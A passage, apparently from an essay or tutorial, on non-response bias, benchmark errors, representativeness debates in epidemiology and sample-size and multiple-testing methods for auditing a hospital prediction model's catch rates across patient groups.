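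The R-indicator is still useful for finding problems. Statistics Netherlands had register data on everyone it selected for a 1998 survey, including those who did not respond. The response rate was 47.2% after one month and 59.7% after two. In the full sample, 12.1% received a social allowance, compared with 10.5% of respondents after one month and 10.4% after two. People with at least one parent born abroad made up 15.0% of the full sample, but 12.9% of respondents after one month and 12.5% after two. The second month of work raised the response rate but made the respondents slightly less like the population, and the R-indicator fell with each additional attempt to contact people.

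*Does more balanced survey response imply less non-response bias?* found that, across a range of household and business surveys, better balance on known characteristics usually went with less bias on other variables. This does not guarantee that a more balanced sample is less biased, but it gives an auditor with two possible samples a reason to prefer the more balanced one. Balance is also easy to check. *weightflow* (2026), a software package for weighting surveys, reports the balance indicator automatically and identifies the characteristic that contributes most to the imbalance.

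The Dutch comparison was possible because officials could link each selected person to a register. Researchers made a similar comparison for surveys of new mothers in England between 2006 and 2018. *External validity of prevalence estimates from the national maternity surveys in England* reports that the women who responded were more likely to be older, married, born in the UK and living in better-off areas than those who did not. But the two groups' babies included similar proportions of boys and of twins. The same respondents could therefore give a good estimate of the share of twins but a poor one of the share of mothers who were married.

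Linked records can be used to test for balance, and sometimes they also contain the missing outcome. Suppose neighbouring hospitals tell the auditor which of the network's patients deteriorated there, instead of giving only a total of 200. The auditor can then look up each patient in the model's log. If the model flagged none of them, the auditor can replace the range of 75% to 85% with the true rate of 75%. The sceptic was right that the original 1,800 records could not settle the matter, but the auditor can also use records from other hospitals.

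Where no such records exist, researchers can follow up the people who did not respond. *Measurement and adjustment of non-response bias based on non-response surveys* (Matsuo, Billiet and colleagues, 2010) describes how the European Social Survey did this in Belgium and Norway with a short list of questions. Some people who refused a long interview may agree to a short one.

### Errors in the benchmarks

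All of these checks depend on outside figures, which also contain errors. After the 2020 US census, the government checked its count by surveying a separate sample of people and looking for them in the census records. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) reports that the national total was too low by 0.24%, a difference that chance could explain. The errors for some groups were much larger.

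These errors can create a disparity where none exists. Suppose exactly half of each group is vaccinated, and an analyst divides a correct count of vaccinated people by the census figure for the group:

| Group | Census error | Apparent vaccination rate when the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | 5.64% too low | 53.0% |
| Hispanic | 4.99% too low | 52.6% |
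| Black | 3.30% too low | 51.7% |
| White, not Hispanic | 1.64% too high | 49.2% |
| Asian | 2.62% too high | 48.7% |

Hispanic people would appear to be 3.4 points ahead of white people, not much less than the five-point gap the hospital auditor is looking for. The analyst could not detect this error from an accurate national total. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) found that the total was close to correct in both 2010 and 2020, while the differences in undercount between groups grew.

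The sample survey used to check the census is uncertain too. The Census Bureau also estimated the population from birth, death and migration records, and the two methods mostly agreed. But for people aged 18 to 29, the survey suggested that the census had missed 2.25% of men and 0.98% of women, while the estimates from records mostly suggested that it had counted too many of both. The survey left out college dormitories, which may explain part of the disagreement.

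A sceptic could rightly object that every benchmark needs another benchmark, without end, but the errors tend to get smaller along the way. The Facebook survey was off by 17 points, late reports changed the official vaccination count by about 5%, and the census was off by 2% to 6% for most of the groups in the table. An error of a few percent in a benchmark is enough to make small gaps between groups hard to detect, but it is too small to explain an estimate that is 17 points too high.

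### How far the doubt reaches

Few people who make the sceptic's argument conclude that data are useless. HRDAG writes that bias "is not insurmountable" and believes that its work on Kosovo had a record of every person killed in the conflict of the late 1990s. Delseny and colleagues suggest that engineers ask whether a system needs a representative dataset, or whether monitoring and backup systems could limit the harm when the data turn out to be incomplete. Bradley and colleagues say that researchers who use an unrepresentative survey should give some other reason to trust its results, such as evidence that whatever made people respond is unrelated to the question. This is close to Norton's demand for local facts.

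Even when no one can prove that the records are representative, some estimates are less doubtful than others, because missing people can change some answers more than others. Suppose one auditor has complete records for group A, where the model caught 80% of cases, and records for 1,900 of group B's 2,000 cases, of which the model caught 1,425, or 75%. Depending on how many of the other 100 cases the model caught, the true rate for group B is between 71.25% and 76.25%. A second auditor also finds a rate of 75% for group B, but has records for only 1,000 of the 2,000 cases, so the true rate could be anything from 37.5% to 87.5%. Neither auditor can show that the records are representative. If the records are accurate, the first can still be certain that the model works worse for group B, but the second cannot rule out that it works better.

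## The view that comparing groups does not require a representative sample

The hospital auditor wants to know the difference between two catch rates, and an estimate of that difference can be accurate even if both rates are wrong. If a sample overstated each group's rate by eight points, the gap would still be five points. Some epidemiologists go further and argue that scientists who compare groups should not aim for a representative sample.

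### Science by controlled comparison

Kenneth Rothman, John Gallacher and Elizabeth Hatch argued in a 2013 paper, *Why Representativeness Should Be Avoided*, that comparing groups does not require a representative sample. They think researchers confuse two kinds of generalisation. Pollsters extrapolate from a sample to the population it came from, whereas scientists try to make correct statements about how nature works, for which they need to compare groups that differ little in other ways. They conclude that a representative sample leads to "particular statements about the world, not general statements about nature".

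Rothman (2014), in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, points out that biologists never look for a representative sample of mice. They prefer mice with nearly identical genes and living conditions, so that only the treatment varies. The best-known human example is Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's study of smoking and death among male British doctors. These men differed from most smokers in sex, social class and nationality, yet scientists generalized the findings widely. Studying only doctors may even have improved the comparison, because smokers and nonsmokers in the same profession differ less in income and access to care.

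The journal printed several commentaries with the paper. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, agrees with the argument and observes that people apply genetic knowledge from fruit flies to humans although nobody thinks flies are typical of humans. But Elwood adds that for studies that measure how frequent something is, "representativeness is critical". Studies that try to measure both frequency and effects run into trouble. The planners of the US National Children's Study advertised a large, nationally representative sample, but their stated aim was to find out how the environment affects children's health. They later changed the sampling design because the original was not feasible alongside the careful measurement this aim required.

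Lorenzo Richiardi, Costanza Pizzi and Neil Pearce were slightly more cautious than Rothman and his co-authors. They thought representativeness was usually unnecessary and often worth avoiding, but not always. They had compared mothers who joined a study over the internet with a representative group, and found that online recruitment did not necessarily bias the links between a mother's education and, for example, her chance of a caesarean. Their simulations also suggested that volunteering causes only weak bias in such links.

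Shah Ebrahim and George Davey Smith, who edited the journal, were not persuaded. They noted that most of the associations in the online sample were weaker than in the representative one, and that the simulations let only one unmeasured cause of disease affect who took part, when several usually do. As a counterexample, they cited a large study of American volunteers in which heavy drinkers had fewer strokes than other people, although alcohol raises blood pressure and high blood pressure causes strokes. They questioned what sort of heavy drinker volunteers for a study of health and lifestyle. Those who do probably exercise, don't smoke and have money. Volunteers who drink little are more like other people who drink little, so the study compares unusually healthy drinkers with fairly ordinary non-drinkers.

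In a later exchange, Rothman, Hatch and colleagues (2016), in *Perils and potentials of self-selected entry to epidemiological studies and surveys*, accept that selection bias can arise among people who sign up online, but deny that a lack of representativeness is the underlying problem. They could have in mind a case like that of the drinkers, where a study with equally health-conscious people in both groups would have been just as unrepresentative but would have given a fairer comparison.

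### Effects that differ between subgroups

Andreas Stang and Karl-Heinz Jöckel raised a different objection. They accepted that a representative sample is unnecessary if an effect is the same for everyone, but thought one helps when the effect varies between subgroups. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014), in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups*, replied that anyone who wants to know how an effect varies should design the study around the subgroups. A random sample contains few people from small subgroups, so it is better to spread the participants evenly across the subgroups.

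Both sides are partly right, as the hospital example shows. Group B's catch rate is 85% for patients under 75 and 65% for older patients. Suppose group A's rates are 85% and 75%, and half of the cases in each group are patients under 75.

| Cases | Catch rate, group A | Catch rate, group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| 75 and over | 75% | 65% | 10 |
| All ages | 80% | 75% | 5 |

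If 80% of the sampled cases in both groups are under 75, the auditor finds catch rates of 83% and 81%, and the gap shrinks to two points. The comparison within each age band is still sound, but the sample has too few patients over 75, who account for the whole gap. Following Rothman's advice, the auditor would sample enough people in each band and report a gap of zero for the young and ten points for the old. This is more useful to the hospital than the single figure of five, because the staff would know to look at older patients. But the auditor can't calculate the overall gap without knowing what share of the target population's cases are over 75. The auditor also has to suspect that age matters before designing a study around it.

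Sikorski and colleagues think that Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch conflated estimating an effect in a particular population with understanding how the effect changes with circumstances. An evenly spread sample is better for understanding how the effect changes. It supports an estimate for the population only if the researcher knows how common each circumstance is there, which researchers usually don't. Sikorski and colleagues also find that no one needs a sample that matches the population in every respect. If the same causes are at work in both, the sample has to match the population only on the other causes that could change the effect. For the hospital, it would have to match on age but presumably not on eye colour.

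### Is a disparity a fact about nature?

The hospital's five-point gap describes one network in one year. It could disappear next year if the network bought new monitors, without any change in the laws of nature. It is therefore a particular statement about the world under the distinction that Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch draw. They accept that public-health professionals may rely on representative samples to describe the health of specific populations, so they did not mean to excuse an auditor who has a poor sample of this network's patients.

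The same goes for the model the auditor is testing. In a letter to the journal, *Is representativeness the right question?*, Schooling and Jones (2014) write that programs for predicting risk are not scientific models, because they do not describe nature consistently across space and time. They cite SCORE, which predicts deaths from heart disease and stroke. It uses the same risk factors throughout Europe but has separate versions for high-risk and low-risk countries, and a country can move from one category to the other. They find such systems immensely useful, and think these systems need representative data and regular updates.

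The *reason* for a disparity can be a scientific generalisation, though. Suppose group B's patients tend to have darker skin, and the model misses some of them because one type of sensor reads less accurately on dark skin. Researchers could establish this in a laboratory with a few dozen volunteers, without a representative sample. Suppose the model catches 80% of group B's cases without this sensor and 70% with it. If half of group B's cases at one hospital wear the sensor, the group's rate is 75% and the gap is five points. At a hospital that uses the sensor for everyone, the gap would be ten points. The laboratory finding holds at both hospitals, but the auditor needs local information to calculate the gap.

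Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, argues on similar grounds that people exaggerate the contrast between describing a population and studying causes. In either case, a result carries over to a target population if researchers know what makes it vary and how common those factors are there. Telling a hospital board how many patients wear the sensor, for instance, would be more convincing than saying that the study's volunteers were typical.

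### Group sizes drop out of the gap

Even as a mere description, a gap has a property that makes the auditor's job easier. It is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{caught}_A}{\text{cases}_A} - \frac{\text{caught}_B}{\text{cases}_B}$$

and neither fraction depends on how large one group is compared with the other. If group B made up 20% of the network's patients instead of 2%, the overall catch rate would be 79% rather than 79.9%, but the gap would still be five points. So an auditor can measure the gap without knowing group B's share of the population, and can take as many people from group B as from group A. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, cite earlier work that recommends equal sampling as an efficient way to assess disparities when researchers do not know the target population.

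This arithmetical argument is the fifth view's best one for auditors. For example, an error in the census count for a minority does no harm if the auditor takes both the number of cases and the number caught from the hospital's own records.

This view applies only to the data used to test a finished model. Changing the groups' shares in the training data changes the model itself and can change the true gap, though sometimes by less than one might expect. Borza and colleagues trained models on intensive-care records and varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100%. Some mix made the model perform equally well for both groups when they split patients by age, but no mix did when they split them by ethnicity or gender.

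Equal group sizes also don't correct for choosing unrepresentative people within a group. If the auditor finds all of the group B patients at one large clinic where the model catches 85% of cases, group B's rate will seem five percentage points higher. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) likewise consider it advisable to recruit extra people from minorities as long as the people recruited from each group are representative of that group.

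### When the bias cancels

Auditors may hope to do without this condition if selection distorts both groups in the same way. Suppose that, in both groups, the hospital's data include 90% of the cases the model caught but only 60% of those it missed.

| Share of cases in the data | Caught cases in data | Missed cases in data | Measured catch rate | True catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: 90% of caught, 60% of missed | 70,560 | 11,760 | 85.7% | 80% |
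| Group B: 90% of caught, 60% of missed | 1,350 | 300 | 81.8% | 75% |
| Group B: 90% of caught, 40% of missed | 1,350 | 200 | 87.1% | 75% |

When selection is the same in both groups (the first two rows), the rates are 5.7 and 6.8 points too high. Most of the error cancels, and the auditor measures a gap of 3.9 points instead of 5. But if the data include only 40% of group B's missed cases, as in the last row, group B appears to be better off by 1.4 points.

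The error does not cancel completely in the first two rows because this kind of selection doesn't add a fixed number of points to each rate. It multiplies the odds, meaning the number of caught cases for each missed one. The true odds are 4 in group A and 3 in group B. If the data include a share $c$ of the caught cases and a share $m$ of the missed ones, the measured odds are the true odds times $c/m$. Here that is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the measured odds are 6 and 4.5. Dividing group A's odds by group B's gives the odds ratio:

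$$\text{measured odds ratio} = \text{true odds ratio} \times \frac{c_A/m_A}{c_B/m_B}$$

When $c/m$ is the same in both groups, the last fraction equals 1 and the odds ratio in the data matches the one in the population. It is 4/3 = 1.33 in the population and 6/4.5 = 1.33 in the data. The groups do not need the same overall chance of being in the data. If the hospital had only 45% of group B's caught cases and 30% of its missed cases, half as many as before, $c/m$ would still be 1.5 and group B's measured catch rate would still be 81.8%.

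An auditor who knows that $c/m is equal in both groups, but does not know its value, can therefore be sure which group the model serves worse, apart from random error. The exact size of the gap is still uncertain. An odds ratio of 1.33 could mean a gap anywhere from just above zero, if the model catches almost everyone or almost no one, to about 7.2 points, if it catches roughly half. Bias shared by all the states may also help to explain why the vaccination surveys ranked most pairs of states correctly but overstated the national figure.

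This cancellation is fragile, however. If group A's numbers stay the same, the measured gap disappears when the data include 45% of group B's missed cases instead of 60%, and it reverses below 45%. The American study is a real example of this problem, since volunteering seems to have favoured healthy people more strongly among heavy drinkers than among others.

### What volunteering did to UK Biobank

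UK Biobank, a large British health study, offers the best evidence on how accurate comparisons between groups remain when the sample is not representative. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) reported in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* that the volunteers lived in less deprived areas than people who did not respond, and were less likely than the general population to smoke or be obese.

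Van Alten and colleagues compared the volunteers with 687,491 people from the 2011 census who fitted the study's age range and lived in the areas from which it recruited. The census had a 95% response rate. In the census data, 9.3% of people reported poor health, compared with 4.4% of the volunteers. The researchers then tested 21 associations between pairs of characteristics, such as age and health, and all of them differed between the two sources by more than chance could explain.

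Some of these associations are group disparities that an auditor might measure. In the census, people born before 1950 were about five percentage points *more* likely than younger people to report poor health, but among the volunteers they were about half a point *less* likely to. So in a study of half a million people, volunteering erased and slightly reversed a gap as large as the one in the hospital example, perhaps because older people in poor health were especially unlikely to travel to an assessment centre. Most of the other associations had the right sign, but some were far off in size. In the census, people in poor health were about 50 points less likely than others to have paid work, compared with only about 30 points among the volunteers.

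Weighting the volunteers to resemble the census removed 87% of the bias on average in the main set of comparisons. That figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because the weights also used the two characteristics in each comparison. When van Alten and colleagues left those two out, the weights still removed about 69%. The second test is closer to an auditor's situation, because an auditor can never weight by the catch rate.

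Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank*. They compared the volunteers with nearly 90,000 people from 18 English and Scottish health surveys, which had an average response rate of 68%, and looked at who later died. In UK Biobank, people who had ever smoked died of heart and circulatory disease at 2.04 times the rate of people who never had, compared with 1.99 times in the surveys. Most other associations were also similar, but some differed. For example, the link between smoking and lung cancer was weaker among the volunteers.

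Van Alten and colleagues object that the surveys may have been unrepresentative too, because nearly a third of people refused. But when they applied their own weights to deaths in UK Biobank, most of the results changed little. The main exception was physical activity. Inactive people died at 1.34 times the rate of very active people before weighting and 2.03 times after.

I think the two studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because they measured outcomes at different times. Batty and colleagues studied deaths that happened after people had joined, so the outcome could not have affected who volunteered. Van Alten and colleagues mostly compared characteristics people already had when they were invited, such as their health and whether they had a job. For a similar reason, Richiardi, Pizzi and Pearce had recommended enrolling pregnant women early, before the complications under study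 could affect who joined. A hospital auditor could similarly fix the list of patients on admission, before the model has flagged anyone, though patients could still drop out of the data later, as the 200 missing group B patients did.

Batty and colleagues also compared ratios, while an auditor usually reports a difference. Death rates were lower among the volunteers. If 1% of nonsmokers and 2% of smokers die in the population, and the rates are half as high among the volunteers, the ratio is 2 in both groups, but the difference is one percentage point in the population and half a point among the volunteers.

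Other research is similarly mixed. Cornish, Tilling and colleagues (2015), in *Using Linkage to Electronic Primary Care Records*, summarize earlier studies as showing that selective participation often biases estimates of how common something is but seems to matter less for associations, with exceptions. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* reports that weighting the volunteers changed the size of genetic effects on 19 traits more often than their direction, though auditors usually care about both.

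Selection that differs between groups is not rare, either. *Alcohol-related Outcomes and All-cause Mortality in the Health 2000 Survey* used Finnish hospital and death records to follow participants and non-participants in a national health survey. Participants' rates of death and alcohol-related harm were close to the population's when broken down by age and sex, but not when broken down by education. The bias was worst among people with less schooling. A survey like this could compare men with women accurately but mislead about the difference between graduates and people who left school early.

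### Evidence that selection works alike in both groups

Geneticists have found a way to check whether selection differs between men and women without using outside data. Apart from the sex chromosomes, men and women should carry the same genetic variants in the same proportions. If some variants are more common among a study's men than among its women, they probably affect men's and women's willingness to take part differently. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* notes that such differences appear in UK Biobank and at the testing company 23andMe, which both rely on people to come forward, but not in studies that enrol people more passively.

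The finding is in dispute. *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits* cites one study that found no sign of sex-specific genetic effects on joining UK Biobank, and another that attributed many of the differences to laboratory probes binding to the wrong chromosomes. The dispute matters because *A theory-based practical solution to correct for sex-differential participation bias* calculates that bias that differs by sex can become very large when few people take part, whereas bias shared by both sexes stays fairly small at any participation rate.

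An auditor could look for a characteristic that ought to be equally common in both groups. If it isn't equally common in the data, either selection or measurement differs between the groups. But finding no difference would be only weak evidence that selection and measurement are the same, since selection might depend on the outcome being compared without depending on the characteristic checked.

More direct evidence has to come from a second source. Suppose the ambulance service identifies for the auditor 400 patients from each group who deteriorated during the year. The auditor checks the model's log to see whether the model flagged each patient, then checks whether the patient is in the audit data. In group A, the audit data include 288 of the 320 patients the model caught (90%) and 48 of the 80 it missed (60%). In group B, they include 270 of the 300 it caught (90%) and 40 of the 100 it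 missed (40%). The percentages for missed patients have margins of error of about ten points, but a difference of 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor now knows that the bias does not cancel and can correct for it by dividing each group's odds of a catch in the audit data by the ratio of its two percentages. This gives 6 / 1.5 = 4 for group A and 6.75 / 2.25 = 3 for group B, which are catch rates of 80% and 75%.

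The ambulance list doesn't have to be representative either. It may, for example, contain too many missed cases because those patients became ill at home. The only requirement is that, within each group, caught patients on the list are as likely to be in the audit data as caught patients who aren't on it, and the same is true for missed patients.

Selection also does not have to be exactly the same in both groups. If the auditor measures catch rates of 85.7% in group A and 81.8% in group B, the odds ratio is 1.33. The auditor can then conclude that the model serves group B worse, unless $c/m$ is at least a third higher in group A than in group B. A follow-up of this kind can show whether such a difference is plausible.

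## How many people from each group are needed

Suppose the auditor has a list of every patient, selects a random sample from it, and obtains an accurate record from staff for everyone selected. This avoids selection bias, but if the sample is too small, chance can still hide the five-point gap or produce a gap where none exists.

### The sample-size formula

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for working out the required size in advance. The auditor first chooses a false-alarm rate, usually 5%, which is the chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The auditor also chooses the power, usually 80%, which is the probability of detecting a gap of a given size when it exists. The total number of patients needed is then

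$$n = \frac{(z_{\text{alarm}} + z_{\text{power}})^2 \left( \dfrac{\sigma_A^2}{p} + \dfrac{\sigma_B^2}{1-p} \right)}{(\tau - u)^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the gap the audit should be able to detect, $u$ is the largest gap the auditor would tolerate (often zero), and $p$ is the share of the sample that comes from group A. The two $z$ values come from the bell curve, and are 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power. Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance, which for a catch rate is

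$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\text{catch rate} \times (1 - \text{catch rate})}{\text{share of patients who deteriorate}}$$

The division is there because only patients who deteriorate provide any information about the catch rate. In the hospital example, $\sigma_A^2$ is 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1, or 1.6, and $\sigma_B^2$ is 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.1, or 1.875. With half the sample from each group and no tolerated gap,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (3.2 + 3.75)}{0.05^2} \approx 21{,}800$$

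The auditor therefore needs about 10,900 patients from each group, of whom about 1,090 will deteriorate. With 5,000 patients from each group, of whom about 500 will deteriorate, the power is only about 47%, so the auditor would miss the gap slightly more often than not.

The required number rises steeply as the gap gets smaller:

| Catch rate in group B (80% in group A) | Gap (points) | Real cases needed per group | Patients needed per group |
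|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15 | 135 | 1,350 |
| 70% | 10 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 75% | 5 | 1,090 | 10,900 |
| 78% | 2 | 6,510 | 65,100 |

Group B has only about 2,000 cases a year, so detecting the two-point gap in the last row would take more than three years of complete records. The auditor also needs more cases if the hospital accepts small gaps. If it accepts gaps of up to two points, showing that a five-point gap is larger than that takes about 3,030 cases per group, instead of the 1,090 needed to show that it is larger than zero.

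Some measures need fewer people than the catch rate. In an example with US census data, Singh and colleagues found that comparing catch rates took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing how often the model made a positive prediction. Comparing positive predictions uses everyone in the sample, and the auditor does not have to find out what happened to them.

The formula also requires a guess at the catch rates, which the auditor does not yet know. Singh and colleagues suggest estimating them from the model's training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study, and treating the result as a rough approximation.

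### Dividing the sample between the groups

In a single random sample of all patients, 2% would be from group B, so the auditor would have to draw 545,000 people to get 10,900 group B patients. The audit needs fewer than that, because such a large sample would include enough group A patients to make the estimate of their catch rate almost exact. The formula with $p$ = 0.98 gives about 299,500 patients, of whom about 5,990 are from group B. That is still nearly 14 times the 21,800 patients the auditor needs when sampling each group separately.

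Equal groups are not quite the best split. The total is smallest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to its $\sigma$:

$$p = \frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_A + \sigma_B}$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after the same Jerzy Neyman. An extra patient improves the estimate more in the group whose results vary more, and results vary more at a catch rate of 75% than at 80%. In the hospital example, the best share for group A is 48%, which saves only about 35 patients out of 21,800 compared with an even split, so the auditor might as well take equal numbers.

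The split matters more when cases are rarer in one group. If only 5% of group B's patients deteriorated, equal groups would require about 33,600 patients in total, and the best split would require about 32,200. With the best split, group B would make up 60% of the sample, or about 19,500 people, nearly everyone in the group.

### This year's patients or future patients

Even in the original example, 10,900 is more than half of the 20,000 group B patients the network treats in a year. Whether such a large share helps the auditor depends on which people the claim is about.

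If the claim concerns only this year's patients, a sample that contains half of them leaves less to chance than the usual formulas assume. The margin of error shrinks by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{\text{number sampled}}{\text{number in the group}}}$$

When the 1,090 cases come from a total of only 2,000 in group B, the margin of error for its catch rate falls from 2.6 points to 1.7. About 840 cases per group would then be enough to detect the five-point gap with 80% power. If the auditor checks all 2,000, there is no sampling error, and the catch rate for the year is 75%.

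But a hospital deciding whether to keep the model cares about patients it has not yet treated, so even this year's complete records are a sample. By chance, the model could have caught a few more or fewer patients. Group B's 2,000 cases then give a margin of about 1.9 points either way, and the original requirement of 1,090 cases per group still applies. The calculation also assumes that next year's patients and their care will be like this year's, which no sample size can guarantee.

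### Small subgroups and false alarms

Suppose one of the network's clinics treats 1,000 group B patients a year, of whom 100 deteriorate. If the model catches 75 of them, its catch rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points. Comparing this clinic with all 98,000 of group A's cases helps very little, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 group B cases. The auditor would have about a 21% chance of detecting a five-point gap. For an 80% chance of detection, the gap would have to be about 13 points.

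Subgroups this small are common once an auditor combines characteristics. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three yes-or-no characteristics, three gender values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. These combine into 2,592 subgroups, even without age. If the network's 100,000 cases were spread evenly among them, each subgroup would have about 39.

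Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If no gaps exist, 100 tests at the 5% significance level will still show about five, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 100 subgroups is tested at 0.05%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to find. Detecting the hospital's gap would then take about 2,600 cases per group, more than group B has in a year.

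The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a less strict method, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. For each subgroup, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large by chance if there were none. The auditor then ranks the 100 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.0005, the next with 0.0010, the next with 0.0015 and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value in the ranking that is below its limit, and reports a gap for that subgroup and for every subgroup ranked before it. If the smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0014 and 0.009, and no later one is below its limit, the auditor reports three gaps, whereas Bonferroni would have allowed only one.

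Auditors often do not know in advance which subgroups to test. A model might work worse above some age, but testing every possible cutoff would take dozens of tests. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) replaces these with a single test, adapted from a method used in educational testing. The auditor sorts people by age and keeps a running total of how far each person's result is above or below the average. If age makes no difference, the total fluctuates around zero, and its largest distance from zero, scaled for sample size, should exceed 1.36 only 5% of the time.

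Group B's catch rate was 85% for patients under 75 and 65% for older patients, with 1,000 cases of each. After the auditor has counted all the younger patients, the model has missed 150 of them, compared with the 250 expected at the group's average rate. The running total is then 100 misses below expectation, or about 5.2 after scaling, so the test easily detects the difference and places the dividing line near age 75. With a sample of only 100 cases, the scaled total would be about 1.2, and the test would often fail to detect the difference.

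In Debelak's simulations, the method had a satisfactory false alarm rate. For characteristics with several unordered categories, such as clinics, it uses half the data to order the categories and the other half for the test. If it used the same data for both, chance differences between the categories would determine the order and then seem to confirm it.

### Why the largest gap is usually too large

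Auditors often summarise many subgroups with one number, such as the gap between the best-served and the worst-served. This number is too high on average, even if every subgroup's estimate is unbiased.

Suppose the model's long-run catch rate for group B is 75% at every one of the network's 25 clinics, and each clinic has 80 group B cases in the year. Each clinic's measured rate will typically be about five points too high or too low, and the lowest of the 25 measured rates will be around 65% on average. An auditor who reports the worst clinic would report a gap of nearly 15 points from group A, though the true gap is five points at every clinic, and the staff there might spend a year looking for a fault the clinic does not have.

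Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six such summaries in simulations, including the gap between the best and worst group, and all six overstated the true differences. The error grew when they divided the same 5,000 people into more groups. An auditor who compares 15 age groups and 40 language groups could therefore conclude that the model treats language groups less equally than age groups merely because there are more language groups.

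For one of the summaries, the variance of the groups' rates, they could calculate the error exactly:

$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average sampling variance}$$

The auditor can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it from the variance of the measured rates. At the 25 clinics, the measured rates would have an average variance of about 0.0023. The sampling variance of a 75% catch rate with 80 cases is 0.75 × 0.25 / 80, which is also about 0.0023, so the subtraction leaves roughly zero. This correction lets the auditor estimate how much the clinics differ overall, but not which clinic is worst or by how much.

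Attaching a margin of error to the corrected figure is difficult. A common method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the original sample and records how much the result varies. But the original sample already contains chance variation, and redrawing adds nearly the same amount again. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance, so the true variance between groups was zero. The bootstrap's 95% intervals never contained zero in 1,000 attempts, and subtracting the sampling variance once did not help. When they subtracted it for both rounds of chance, the intervals contained zero 99.7% of the time.

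They then audited a model that predicts income from US census records, a standard test case in fairness research. The model's catch rate appeared to differ clearly between races and between age groups, but when they applied the correction, the intervals for these differences included zero.

Publishing only significant gaps causes a similar exaggeration in a single comparison. With 100 cases per group, a gap must be at least about 12 points to be significant at the 5% level. The hospital's true gap is five points, so any audit of that size that detects it will report a gap more than twice as large.

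### Tests that adapt to group size

Auditors commonly skip significance tests and flag any gap above a fixed limit, such as 10 points. This treats a gap among ten people the same as a gap among ten thousand. Kearns and colleagues suggest multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population, so that small groups with uncertain results count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people an audit is supposed to protect. They are right. If the limit for the multiplied gap is one point, group B, with 2% of the cases, would have to be 50 points from the average before the auditor could call the model unfair.

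It is better to measure the uncertainty for each group, but the usual formula does this badly for very small groups. If the model catches four out of four cases, the formula gives a catch rate of 100% with a margin of error of zero, even though four cases are too few to show that the model never misses one.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use two methods in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If there are at least 30 people with each outcome, both inside the group and outside it, the auditor uses the ordinary bell-curve test. Otherwise, the auditor starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates this with the data, and finds the range that contains 95% of the updated probability. If the model catches four cases out of four, the range for its catch rate runs from 48% to 99%. The auditor reports a gap only if the 95% range for the difference between the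 groups excludes zero.

For a group this small, the starting assumption matters. Treating all rates as equally plausible has the same effect as adding two imaginary patients, one caught and one missed. Neyman wanted to avoid such assumptions, but here the auditor has to make one. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that the starting assumption is a choice. In a group of several hundred, the two imaginary patients hardly matter.

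They also calculated the smallest group in which the test can detect a disadvantage. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least nine members of a ten-person group before the test detects one. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, and at that size the model must reject all of them. In a smaller group, even rejecting every member would not be evidence that the model disadvantages the group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls this a "no-power zone".

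Researchers repeated an audit on 20 random splits of data about criminal defendants. A fixed 10-point limit flagged one small group in roughly half of the splits, while the researchers' own test found no violation in any of them. This consistency is weak evidence that the test works, because a test that can hardly ever detect anything would also be consistent. The more useful result came from a large group in the census data, where their test detected a smaller gap that the fixed limit missed.

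In very large groups, a gap can be statistically significant even when it is too small to matter. With 50,000 cases in each group, a gap of half a percentage point is significant, though a hospital might reasonably ignore it. Setting a tolerated gap in advance, as in the sample-size formula, prevents such small gaps from counting as failures.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the same test into a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. A subgroup with a gap of 15 points and an interval from 4 to 26 scores 4. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero.

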